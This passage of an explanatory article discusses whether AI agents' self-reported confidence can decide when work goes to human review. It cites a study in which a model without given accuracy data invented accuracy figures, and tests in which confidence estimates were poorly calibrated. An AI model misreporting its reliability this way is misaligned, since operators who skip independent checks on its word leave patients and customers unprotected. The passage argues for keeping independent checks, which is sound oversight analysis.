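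Developers may also be able to train agents to apply the cost rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as referring the decision to a person. This raised the share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting the model reason at length as well raised it to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the model chose almost perfectly, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. But the prompt gave the likely accuracy of the model's prediction, so the training taught it to use a probability, which is much easier than producing an accurate one. Without that information, the model invented accuracy figures and made the right choice only about 84% of the time.

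Kaddour and colleagues say that if agents' estimates were well calibrated, developers could automatically accept work with high estimates and send the rest to people. They call this dangerous when the estimates are poorly calibrated, as they were in the team's own tests. AI companies' statements about their own tests in 2026 also support caution. OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, and the same applies to an operator's clean record. A hospital or bank also can't treat Anthropic's audit scores as its own error rate.

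Even if an agent's confidence becomes better calibrated on average, its self-report and its work can still fail for the same reason, such as a misread drug dose. An independent check, such as a pharmacist reading the original prescription, can catch the mistake because it doesn't rely on the agent's reading.

An operator can use a confidence report to add checks or to remove them. If a hospital independently checks every dose and adds a second check when the system reports low confidence, a wrongly high report leaves the patient no worse off than no report would, and a wrongly low one takes some extra staff time. If the hospital instead skips the check when reported confidence is high, a wrongly high report removes the patient's only protection. On current evidence, self-reports are good enough to justify adding checks in high-stakes work, but not skipping them.

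That policy requires time for an independent check, but a pilot with ice on the wings must act within seconds, on either the decision aid's report or her own judgement. The independent check therefore has to happen before the flight, in tests that compare the aid's reports with known outcomes in the conditions she will meet.
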